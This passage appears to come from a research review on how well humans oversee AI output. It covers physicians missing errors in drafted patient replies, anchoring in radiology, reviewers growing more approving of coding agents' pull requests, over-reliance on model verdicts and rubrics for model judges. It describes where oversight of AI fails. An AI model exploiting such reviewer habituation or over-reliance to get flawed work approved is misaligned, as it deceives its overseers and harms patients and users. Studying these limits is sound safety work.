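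The cardiology audit tests more directly whether evidence can make up for using the same model to write and check answers. GPT-5.4 wrote all the answers in that study and later served as the second judge, when it saw its own claims one at a time next to passages from the guidelines. It refuted 234 of the 284 hallucinations (82%), although these may have been the easier ones, since GPT-4.1-mini had already caught all 284.

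## When a person checks or repairs the work

The cardiology audit relied on an internist to judge which claims were actually wrong, and many organizations also have a person do the final check of AI-generated work. Doctors' replies to patients are a good test of this arrangement. Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal, and a physician is supposed to correct each draft before sending it.

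### Four faulty drafts

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation of this task in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to the PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. A physician got credit for a faulty draft only if the error was gone from the reply they sent in the simulation.

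On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and at least 13 physicians missed each draft. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error. Yet in a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, adds that 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts went out with no edits. If two thirds went out with the error still in them, then in roughly a fifth to a third of cases a physician changed something but left the error in place. Some may have polished the tone without noticing the mistake, and others may have noticed it but repaired it badly, so edits to a draft are poor evidence that someone has checked it.

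The review still did some good. Before it, 14 of the 18 drafts (78%) were sound. If the physicians introduced no errors into those drafts, removing a third of the errors raised the share of sound replies to about 85%.

Doctors outside a simulation can ignore a draft, so the two-thirds figure does not measure how often wrong messages reach real patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. Doctors who pick which drafts to use may avoid some of the worst ones, but they have no reason to reject a draft that reads well and contains only a subtle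 error.

### Working out what the right answer would be

Before looking for errors, a reviewer has to work out what the patient asked, what the medical record says and what a good reply would contain. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that this step can cancel the benefit of using a model. Their preprint is about policing, where models may summarize evidence or assess risks. To find an error in such an analysis, they say, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently, in which case the model was not needed. A reviewer who can do neither is not really checking the analysis.

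Checking work often takes less time than producing it. An accountant can compare a report's figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold with the filing in a minute, but writing the report takes much longer. Omissions take more work to check. Someone has to read all fifty witness statements to know that a summary of them has left out nothing important. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from recorded conversations, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

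Sometimes the reviewer doesn't have the evidence needed to judge the work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a programmer reviewing a short list of changes that passed their tests. The programmer may still be unable to tell whether the tests exercised the relevant behavior, or which of the agent's decisions carried the most risk. In a codebase too large for anyone to inspect in full, that evidence exists only if the surrounding system recorded it.

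### Looking for the error

Reviewers can miss an error even when they have all the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

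These radiologists were rating images, not editing drafts, so the percentages do not carry over to patient messages. But they could see the mammograms themselves, so missing information cannot explain the result. Seeing an answer first evidently changed what they concluded from the mammograms, and experience only partly protected them.

People catch a much larger share of errors when finding them is the whole job. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports a test in which researchers put common mistakes into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the mistakes, and a group of attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. Some of the mistakes, such as misspellings, were easier to see than wrong medical advice, so the comparison with the patient messages is loose. Still, part of the gap probably comes from the task, because the physicians in the message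 study were there to answer patients, and a fluent draft looks like an answer even when it contains an error.

Deadlines probably make people more likely to miss an AI tool's errors. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) followed a newsroom where people made short news videos with an AI tool. An editor traced 11 of the 15 major errors in their drafts to the tool. The creators had accepted and filmed these errors, although the work was in their own field. The count leaves out any errors they caught before filming, so it can't be used to work out what share they caught.

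### Deciding whether it matters

A reviewer who finds a fault may reasonably leave it alone. The patient-message simulation could not show when this happened, because a physician who saw an error and thought it harmless got the same score as one who never saw it.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 model-written drafts and found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked with the drafts deleted the invented treatment, and the least experienced one left it in. The same physicians had also written notes by hand for the six cases with omissions, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the model's draft.

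The study takes this as a sign that the missing items were not very important. It could also mean that physicians and the model overlook the same things, which would make a physician a weak check on those omissions. Counting what each left out cannot show which explanation is right, so someone has to judge separately how much harm each omission could do.

In the two-month pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated errors from 0 to 5 by the harm they could cause if nobody corrected them. But the physicians evaluated only 356 of the 7,545 notes, and they could rate only the errors they noticed.

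### Repairing the draft

People who edit a draft tend to keep much of it. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 beginners who wrote audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on the screen. Each participant wrote one from scratch, edited a draft made with a basic prompt, and edited a better draft made with professional guidelines. The better drafts saved time and effort, while the weaker ones led to more deletion and heavy rewriting. With both, the existing wording could anchor the edits, and some subtle inaccuracies remained. Professionals might do better, though the examples of the physicians and the newsroom give little reason to assume so.

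Repair can also take more work than it saves. Do and colleagues cite research on translation in which correcting poor machine output sometimes took more effort than translating from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports a similar finding for patient messages. Researchers there used a tool that compares AI replies with real ones to analyze 146,000 conversations, and concluded that physicians may spend more time editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

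The amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors a person has fixed. Clinicians in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* corrected names, doses and test details, but they also turned paragraphs into lists and moved material between sections. A percentage of changed text would include both the corrections and the reformatting.

Human repair can work very well. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a garbled word often looks wrong, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read as smoothly as the text around them.

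### Letting the model do the rewriting

If people are better at judging a draft than at rewriting it, they could write down what is wrong and leave the rewriting to a model. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to produce detailed captions for about 4,000 video clips. A person first labels features that are easy to miss, such as camera shake or a shift in focus. A model drafts a caption from the labels. The person then writes a critique saying what is wrong or missing and how to fix it, and the model rewrites the caption. If the result is still wrong, the person revises the critique and the model tries again.

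This arrangement makes a bad critique visible. Someone who writes "the man is not wearing white" will probably get back a caption with no color or the wrong one, and then has to add that he is wearing black. Cen and colleagues say that annotators worked faster and more accurately this way than when they edited captions by hand. But the annotators were not typical reviewers. The researchers accepted about 3% of more than 600 applicants, all with experience in fields such as filmmaking, and gave them a month of paid training.

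To find out which qualities of a critique matter, Cen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the critiques in three ways. To make them inaccurate, it replaced a correct point with a false one or made a false complaint about a caption that needed no change. Incomplete critiques lacked a necessary correction, and unconstructive ones identified the error but not how to fix it. The researchers then trained a captioning model on each version and tested it on held-out clips. The caption score in the table measures how closely the model's wording overlaps with a reference caption. The other column shows how often the model ranked the corrected caption above the original draft, with 50% expected from guessing.

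| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Preferred the corrected caption |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method, with a second human reviewer | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Before the second reviewer's corrections | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% |

Inaccurate critiques did the most harm and left the model no better than chance at telling a corrected caption from a draft. In the reliability formula, they resemble false alarms that lead to breakage, while incomplete critiques resemble a low catch rate and unconstructive ones a low fix rate. This order isn't a reliable general ranking, because the three kinds of critique may not have been equally flawed. The scores also come from models trained on the critiques, so they measure how useful the critiques are for training, and only indirectly how many errors would remain in a caption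 rewritten from a bad critique.

The gap between the first two rows is more informative about human review. The annotators were carefully selected and had a month of training, yet a second person's corrections still raised the preference score by almost 17 points. Cen and colleagues also paid annotators a bonus for work in which the reviewer found no errors, and paid reviewers for valid corrections. Few workplaces give reviewers a comparable incentive to keep looking for errors.

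### Whether reviewers become less careful

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed individual reviewers for up to six months, whereas the studies above observed people for a limited time or looked at finished work. Their data come from public software projects in 2025, when coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin were submitting pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. A reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes, or comment without giving a verdict. They selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews and a median of 17 per person.

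One paper compares the early and late halves of each person's reviews. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. When the same reviews are divided into tenths, approvals rise from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fall from 11.2% to 5.6%. The paper's text also gives 11.2% and 5.6% as the rates of change requests for the early and late halves, but its table implies a smaller fall between the halves, from about 9% to 7%.

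Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths. Most of that rise, 9 points, came from a drop in reviews that only commented, from about 61% to 52%, rather than from a drop in refusals.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people inspect less after many uneventful reviews. Another possibility is that the code improved, since all four main agents received updates during 2025. In that case, it was reasonable for reviewers to approve more of it. Teams may also have learned which jobs to give the agents, making later requests easier to get right.

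To test whether reviewers had become more lenient, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human-written requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for people's requests had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents' requests. This is strong evidence against a general loosening of standards, which should have raised both rates. The comparison can't rule out an improvement in agents' code, which would produce the same divergence.

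A further analysis separates the effect of the number of reviews a person had done from that of the calendar date. If updates to the agents were responsible for the rise in approval, approval should follow the date. Instead, it rose with experience for 65% of the reviewers in this analysis and with the date for only 46%. This is the paper's best evidence against the explanation that the agents' code improved, but it is not very strong, because experience and date always increase together for any one person and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer. Experience can also improve the code itself, since a reviewer who also instructs the agent can get better at instructing it.

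The requests stayed about the same size, so having less to read does not explain why reviewers approved more. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. Ten changed lines in a login system may need more thought than a thousand lines of routine test data.

Yu and colleagues rely most on comments as evidence. Between the first and last tenths, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the people whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that someone who had merely come to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. But a comment on a line usually records a problem or a question, so a reviewer who still reads every line will comment less when the code is better. Approvals also need fewer comments than refusals. The correlation is therefore to be expected whether reviewers inspected less closely or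 the code improved.

The waiting time doesn't settle the question either, because nobody measured how much of it reviewers spent reading. The median time from the opening of a request to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a longer queue with less active reading.

The study shows that many reviewers became more approving of agents' work in particular. It is still unknown whether they also missed more errors, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality. Planting a few errors among the later requests would answer the question, as would counting the defects found in code after its approval. The researchers suggest showing reviewers their own approval trends next to later defects, which would produce some of the missing data.

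### Oversight by law

Many government policies assume that human review works. In 2022, Ben Green, now a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people appear unable to do the oversight those policies expect of them. One reason, according to the Ford School's (2025) summary of his comments to the *Financial Times*, is that overseers handle many cases on tight schedules. Even so, Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

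If Green is right, such a rule can do harm even when an agency follows it exactly, because the agency can cite its reviewer as grounds for calling a doubtful system safe and then has less reason to test the system.

Defenders of human review reply that people do more than detect errors. Relins and Birks, who are skeptical about general-purpose models, accept this for narrow tools such as a risk score. Without recalculating the score, an official can use information the tool lacks to judge whether it makes sense for the case, and can take responsibility for the decision. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also say that humans often perform badly when reviewing an algorithm's output.

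Solove and Matsumi's two claims are compatible, because a person may be the right one to make a decision and still be bad at noticing errors in the summary they are given. The authority to reject a draft helps only when the reviewer sees a reason to reject it. If the reviewer has no realistic chance of finding an error, making them responsible for it mostly determines who gets blamed.

Context is the more promising part of the reply, but the patient-message simulation did not really test it because its physicians were answering invented messages. A doctor who stopped a patient's medication last week might well catch a draft that tells the patient to keep taking it, because the doctor already knows the right answer and can check the draft with almost no effort.

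## People, models and combinations compared on the same task

A person checking a model's work may have information the model lacks. For example, a doctor reviewing a drafted reply may have just stopped the patient's medication. In other cases the model has more relevant knowledge than the person, who may then add nothing or overrule a right answer. Researchers can find out which happens by giving people, models and combinations of the two the same task and scoring them all the same way.

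### Reproducing published research

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams to check published social science. The teams worked at seven one-day events between February and November 2024. Each team received an article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few results, look for coding errors and propose two further statistical tests. The experiment compares ways of checking, but people wrote the articles, so it does not cover errors peculiar to AI drafts.

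The 33 human-only teams used no AI tools. The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT (GPT-4 or GPT-4o) however they liked. The organizers asked the 35 AI-led teams to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article, code or data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
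| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The organizers had already reproduced the results by changing little more than file paths, so this was the easy part of the task. A competent team mostly had to get the code to run, and ChatGPT could hardly improve on 94%.

The search for errors is a better test. Brodeur and colleagues call an error major if it could affect the article's claims, for instance by changing the variable the article tries to explain. Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.006). AI-assisted teams found more minor errors, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

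It isn't clear why the teams with ChatGPT found fewer major errors. They may have spent time writing prompts that the human-only teams spent reading code. But the assisted teams that wrote more prompts found more errors, though that difference could be due to chance. The human-only advantage may not be general, because human-only teams working in Stata, one of the two statistics programs in the experiment, found significantly more major errors than every other group.

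Many of the AI-led teams found no errors at all, though they did not report more false errors than the other teams. In focus groups the following spring, members of the AI-led teams described hallucinations, files too long for the model to process and round after round of debugging.

Those problems come largely from the chat interface used in 2024. The coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested open files and run programs themselves, so a current agent would very likely reproduce more than 37% of such results. Brodeur and colleagues call the figure a lower bound. The comparison between human-only and assisted teams may also be out of date, because a newer model could point out major errors that GPT-4o missed, but could also lead people to check less carefully.

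### Choosing a repair for a failed agent

The reproduction teams only had to find errors. Getting a failed agent to succeed also requires choosing what to change, and *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) compares ways of making that choice. Liao and Liang took logs of failed attempts and listed possible repairs, each of which replaces one action and lets the agent continue from there. A repair's value is how much it raises the agent's chance of success compared with keeping the original action. They estimated this by having the agent finish the task several times from each starting point.

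Using an agent's own trial runs to choose repairs for its failures works well. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, repairs chosen this way raised Qwen2.5-7B's chance of success by 0.71 more than randomly chosen ones. When a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, did the trial runs instead, the smaller agent lost 0.25 of that gain. In one failure, the larger model succeeded even without the repair that helped the smaller one most, so its trial runs didn't show that repair's benefit. Twenty of the larger model's trial runs per repair were about as useful as one of the smaller agent's own.

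Reading the log, as a person usually would, has a different weakness. Liao and Liang had Qwen3.8-flash read the logs of 30 ALFWorld failures where earlier trials had found a repair that helped. The repairs it named were worth 0.53 less than those chosen by the agent's own trials. The log omits the contents of closed containers. Giving the model that information reduced the gap to 0.19, but it still picked the best moment for the repair in fewer than half of the cases. In a small grid world where everything is visible, the gap was only 0.06.

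Liao and Liang also report the choices of one human reader, but one reader is weak evidence of how well people do this task. The study's intervals come from resampling the failures, so they account for chance in which failures were included but not in which reader took part. Adding more failures would narrow the intervals without fixing this. Readers can differ a lot. Some of the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed became more approving and others became less approving, so a study of one reviewer could have found either trend. A statistically insignificant gap between one reader and a model also wouldn't show that the two are equally good, because a large difference can go undetected in a small set of failures.

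### Giving people the uncertain cases

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared hundreds of people with a model at judging whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. The model checked each sentence 50 times, each time searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning from them and giving a verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

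The model was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people, whom the researchers recruited online without testing their fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time. About five people rated each sentence, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters 71.3%. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the model's on the rest gave the right answer for 89.3% of all sentences.

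The gain is small because only 14.6% of the sentences are uncertain, so an advantage of 10.8 points on them adds 1.6 points overall. Even that figure may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cut-off using results on the same sentences. On the other hand, they counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, which lowers the scores of people who admit doubt.

### Evidence without a verdict

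Jain and colleagues then tried to help people with the uncertain sentences. They drew raters from the same pool as before and divided them into ten groups, one without help and nine that saw different parts of the model's work. They tried to spread raters who had taken part in the first round evenly across the groups. Only showing the search results with the model's selected quotations significantly raised accuracy across the 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. Displays that added the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence brought no significant improvement.

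The reason becomes visible when the sentences are split by whether the model's own verdict was right.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below unaided raters |
| The same, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly below unaided raters |

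Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts tended to follow them even when they were wrong, which is called over-reliance. The model was wrong about two in five of these sentences, so the harm from following it largely cancelled the benefit. Raters could judge the quotations for themselves, and a quotation can support the right answer even when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. An overall verdict alone did not cause significant over-reliance, but a verdict with either reasoning or a confidence score did.

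One group of raters saw two arguments from the model, one for each verdict. They didn't over-rely on the model, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. Jain and colleagues suspect these raters may have ignored the arguments.

The ranking holds for hard sentences. If a model is right 95% of the time, following its verdict causes few errors, and the fuller display could give better results.

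In a further round, 264 raters were given quotations to help them, and the accuracy of the combined system rose to 91.3%, from 89.3% without help. The quotations may not explain the whole gain, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again and many may have had practice. They also rated about 15 sentences an hour, compared with 25 in the first round, though they had only the harder sentences to rate. In a final round, practised raters without any help reached 90.3% in combination with the model, so practice may explain at least half of the gain. By then quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the model's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone.

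Models that check other models can also rely too heavily on those models' conclusions. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), a model has to find where in a chain of agents a defect began, using a record that includes a field with the agents' own conclusion. Deleting that field raised GPT-4.1 Mini's success rate from 4.1% to 45.2% when the conclusion was wrong, but lowered it from 70.5% to 55.7% when the conclusion was right. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 8.7% to 35.4% when the conclusion was wrong and fell from 80.6% to 71.6% when it was right.

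With either model, deleting the agents' conclusion helps overall only if the conclusion is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. In the cases Claude audited, it was wrong 27% of the time, so deleting it raised the overall success rate only slightly, from about 61% to 62%. The paper does not recommend deleting the conclusion in every system.

### Too little response to a confident model

Jain and colleagues left the confident cases to the model and tested help only on the less certain ones. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measured how people used a model's estimate at every level of confidence. Online participants judged whether statements were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimated probability that the statement was true, could follow a link to a Google search, and learned the right answer after each judgment.

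Call the estimate *x*. The researchers had calibrated it, so that statements with an estimate of 0.9 were true 90% of the time. A system that simply goes with the more likely answer is therefore right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of right answers from people who see the estimate. Automation is better when

*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and otherwise a person should decide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who see an estimate of 0.95 are right 88% of the time. Automating those cases would gain 7 points. At an estimate of 0.55, automation is right only 55% of the time, and people who can search the web and reach 70% should keep the decision.

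When GPT-4o's estimate was near either end of the scale, and so confident, people did worse than they would have by following it. Agarwal and colleagues call this under-response, because people changed their minds less than the estimate justified. This happened almost entirely because people were overconfident in what they had found out for themselves. They gave GPT-4o's estimate about the right weight. If this is typical, assuring reviewers that the model is reliable would not address their overconfidence in their own information.

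People also made less effort when the estimate was confident. The researchers measured effort by time spent, clicks on the search link and participants' own reports of using other sources. Part of the decline is sensible, since a search adds little when the answer is already nearly certain. The decline only slightly reduced the quality of what people found.

Showing people every estimate was better than hiding the confident ones, even though people worked less when they saw them. This is because the measured curve *V* bent upward. For example, two statements might have estimates of 0.5 and 0.9. If people learn only that the average is 0.7, their accuracy on both is *V*(0.7). If they see each estimate, their accuracy is the average of *V*(0.5) and *V*(0.9), which is higher when the curve bends upward.

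Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to predict the accuracy of five arrangements and then tested them on people. Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The best arrangement automated the confident cases and showed people the estimate on the rest, but having people judge the rest without the estimate was statistically just as good. When people had to decide every case, seeing the estimate clearly helped, and a signal with three levels worked as well as an exact probability.

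So where the rules allow automation, nearly all the gain comes from dividing the cases between the model and people. Showing people the model's estimate is useful mainly when a person must decide every case. Jain and colleagues gained more from assistance on uncertain cases because their raters received quotations, whereas an estimate near 0.5 gives a person almost no information. This also helps to explain why one study found over-reliance and the other under-response. A verdict with a paragraph of reasoning influences people much more than a bare estimate of 0.55, even if the model is no more confident.

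The predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption can fail if people and the model rely on the same information, because they then tend to be uncertain about the same cases. In the experiment, people's assessments were only weakly correlated with the model's (0.13 to 0.20). The assumption would be more likely to fail for a reviewer who reads mainly what the model has retrieved.

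GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment ran in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues have since recalculated the best arrangement using estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. People would still receive some cases, though far fewer, and the combination would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. The calculation combines the new model's estimates with the 2024 participants' behavior and applies to short factual statements. It suggests that small advantages for combinations measured in 2024 may have disappeared, at least on tasks like this one.

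### When people would do better to defer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) chose questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban that most participants could not answer. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. The researchers picked the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

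Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation. Agreeing with the model every time would have given them 75%.

Participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they ended up wrong in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model was right. They therefore corrected about 38% of the wrong answers and went wrong on about 18% of the right ones, a ratio of roughly 2 to 1. By the reliability formula, a check on work that is right 75% of the time improves accuracy only if this ratio is above 3 to 1. In 20 of the 72 successes, GPT-3.5 itself supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer by probing it in different ways.

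Before the conversation, half of the participants read arguments from the model for both answers. They moved less toward the model's own answer and were more often right when the model was wrong, though the second result comes from an exploratory analysis. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant effect on accuracy. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect either.

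In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and outside sources. The 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and argument, then did about 20 minutes of online research without AI. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time.

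The research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. The list of points may even have done harm, since first-wave participants who received it did significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, which had better instructions and a $15 bonus for most right answers.

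Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model outperformed both people and models working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when the conversation went beyond one exchange. They think participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which happens less often as models improve.

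### Pointing people to possible errors

A model can also point to possible errors and leave the judgment to the person. In an early OpenAI test of this, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), models that are now long out of date were trained to criticize summaries. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. When someone had deliberately written a misleading summary, assisted readers found the intended flaw about 50% more often.

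Most of the flaws that assisted readers reported came straight from the model's criticisms. But the model had to produce a criticism even when the summary was perfect, and a count of flaws found does not penalize criticism of a sound summary.

*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes a field experiment on highlighting that Accenture and MIT ran, in which 140 Accenture research staff used ChatGPT output to write two executive summaries within 70 hours. *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* (Stackpole) explains that orange highlighting marked statements that might be untrue, blue marked material from the prompt that the output had left out, and purple marked text that matched the prompt or other sources. One group saw all three colors, another saw only the error and omission highlights, and a third saw no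 highlighting.

People with all three colors caught more errors and omissions but took longer. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, the researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the two warning colors also improved accuracy, without a significant increase in time. Neither Chakraborty nor Stackpole gives the size of any effect or the share of highlights that were wrong. Chakraborty is also the chief responsible AI officer at Accenture, which built the tool. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for buying such a tool, though it is a reasonable basis for testing one.

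Afterwards, all three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Chakraborty takes this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to spot errors. It could equally mean that people relied on the highlighting to find errors and learned little from it, in which case they would do no better without it the next day.

### Why the findings differ

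Some of the disagreement between these experiments comes from how the researchers set them up.

| Study | When people saw the model's view | Time | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | During the work, if they asked for it | Up to seven hours for every team | Results reproduced, errors found |
| Jain and colleagues | Before rating | Varied between rounds | Right verdicts |
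| Agarwal and colleagues | Before judging | As long as people chose, with time recorded | Right verdicts |
| Recchia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | After a first guess | About 7 minutes per question | Right answers |
| Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 | After a first guess | About 20 minutes of research per question | Right answers |
| Chakraborty | Together with the draft | Up to 70 hours, with time recorded | Errors and omissions found |

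How much help appears to benefit reviewers depends most on how success is measured. Saunders and colleagues and the Accenture researchers counted errors found, and both report that people found more with help. When researchers score the final verdict instead, people also lose points for overturning correct answers, and the benefit mostly shrinks or disappears.

The reproducibility experiment doesn't fit this pattern, because it counted errors and the assisted teams still found fewer major ones. But those teams had to think of what to ask ChatGPT, whereas the OpenAI readers were given criticisms from a model trained to write them.

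An apparent benefit can also become a loss when both groups have equal time. The assisted reproduction teams had the same seven hours as the others, so any time they spent using ChatGPT came out of their other work. In the Accenture experiment, the people with full highlighting took longer, which may explain some of the extra errors they caught. A fair test would give the people without highlighting the same amount of time. But more time alone isn't enough, as the freelancers with 20 minutes per question still did no better than GPT-4.

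Asking people for their own answer first is a common remedy for over-reliance, but it did little for the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study. On average, they gave GPT-3.5's answer a probability of 0.53 before talking to the model and 0.81 afterwards. People whose first guess is close to chance have little reason to stick to it. The remedy should work better for reviewers with real grounds for an opinion, such as an accountant who reads the filing first.

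How well a combination does also depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task to begin with. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone. Combinations tended to beat both when the person was better, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The fact-checking results fit this pattern, since people beat the model on the 280 uncertain sentences and improved the combined result there. On the law and Lojban questions, people started 20 points behind the model, and their changes to its answers lowered accuracy. The reproducibility teams are again the exception, because people were far ahead of ChatGPT and still gained nothing measurable from using it.

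## Lists of conditions the work must meet

The reproduction teams that used ChatGPT had to work out for themselves what to ask it. A written list of conditions specifies in advance what a reviewer should look for. Each condition is a single requirement that the reviewer judges separately, and a rule then combines the verdicts into one decision about the work.

### Turning a request into conditions

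Researchers who use models as judges usually call a list of conditions the work must meet a rubric, a term borrowed from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes increasingly detailed rubrics. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, each as narrow as possible.

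Suppose a bank asks for "an accurate report on Boeing's costs". The request could become these conditions:

- The cost of goods sold matches the filing.
- Every percentage follows from the amounts in the report.
- The filing supports every cause that the report gives for a change.
- The report mentions every cost that changed by more than 10%.

A program can compare the amounts and recompute the percentages, but judging the causes takes a reader who understands both texts. To judge whether the report leaves out a cost, the reviewer has to read through the filing. The faulty draft with $71.2 billion would fail the condition on the cost of goods sold but pass the condition on percentages, since 8.3% follows from that wrong amount.

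Small differences in wording can change a verdict. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, built a system that compares doctors' bills with their notes. One of its requirements is that the notes give the type of wound, "(small, superficial, uncomplicated)". They acknowledge that a model can't tell from this wording whether the notes must mention all three qualities or the words are only examples.

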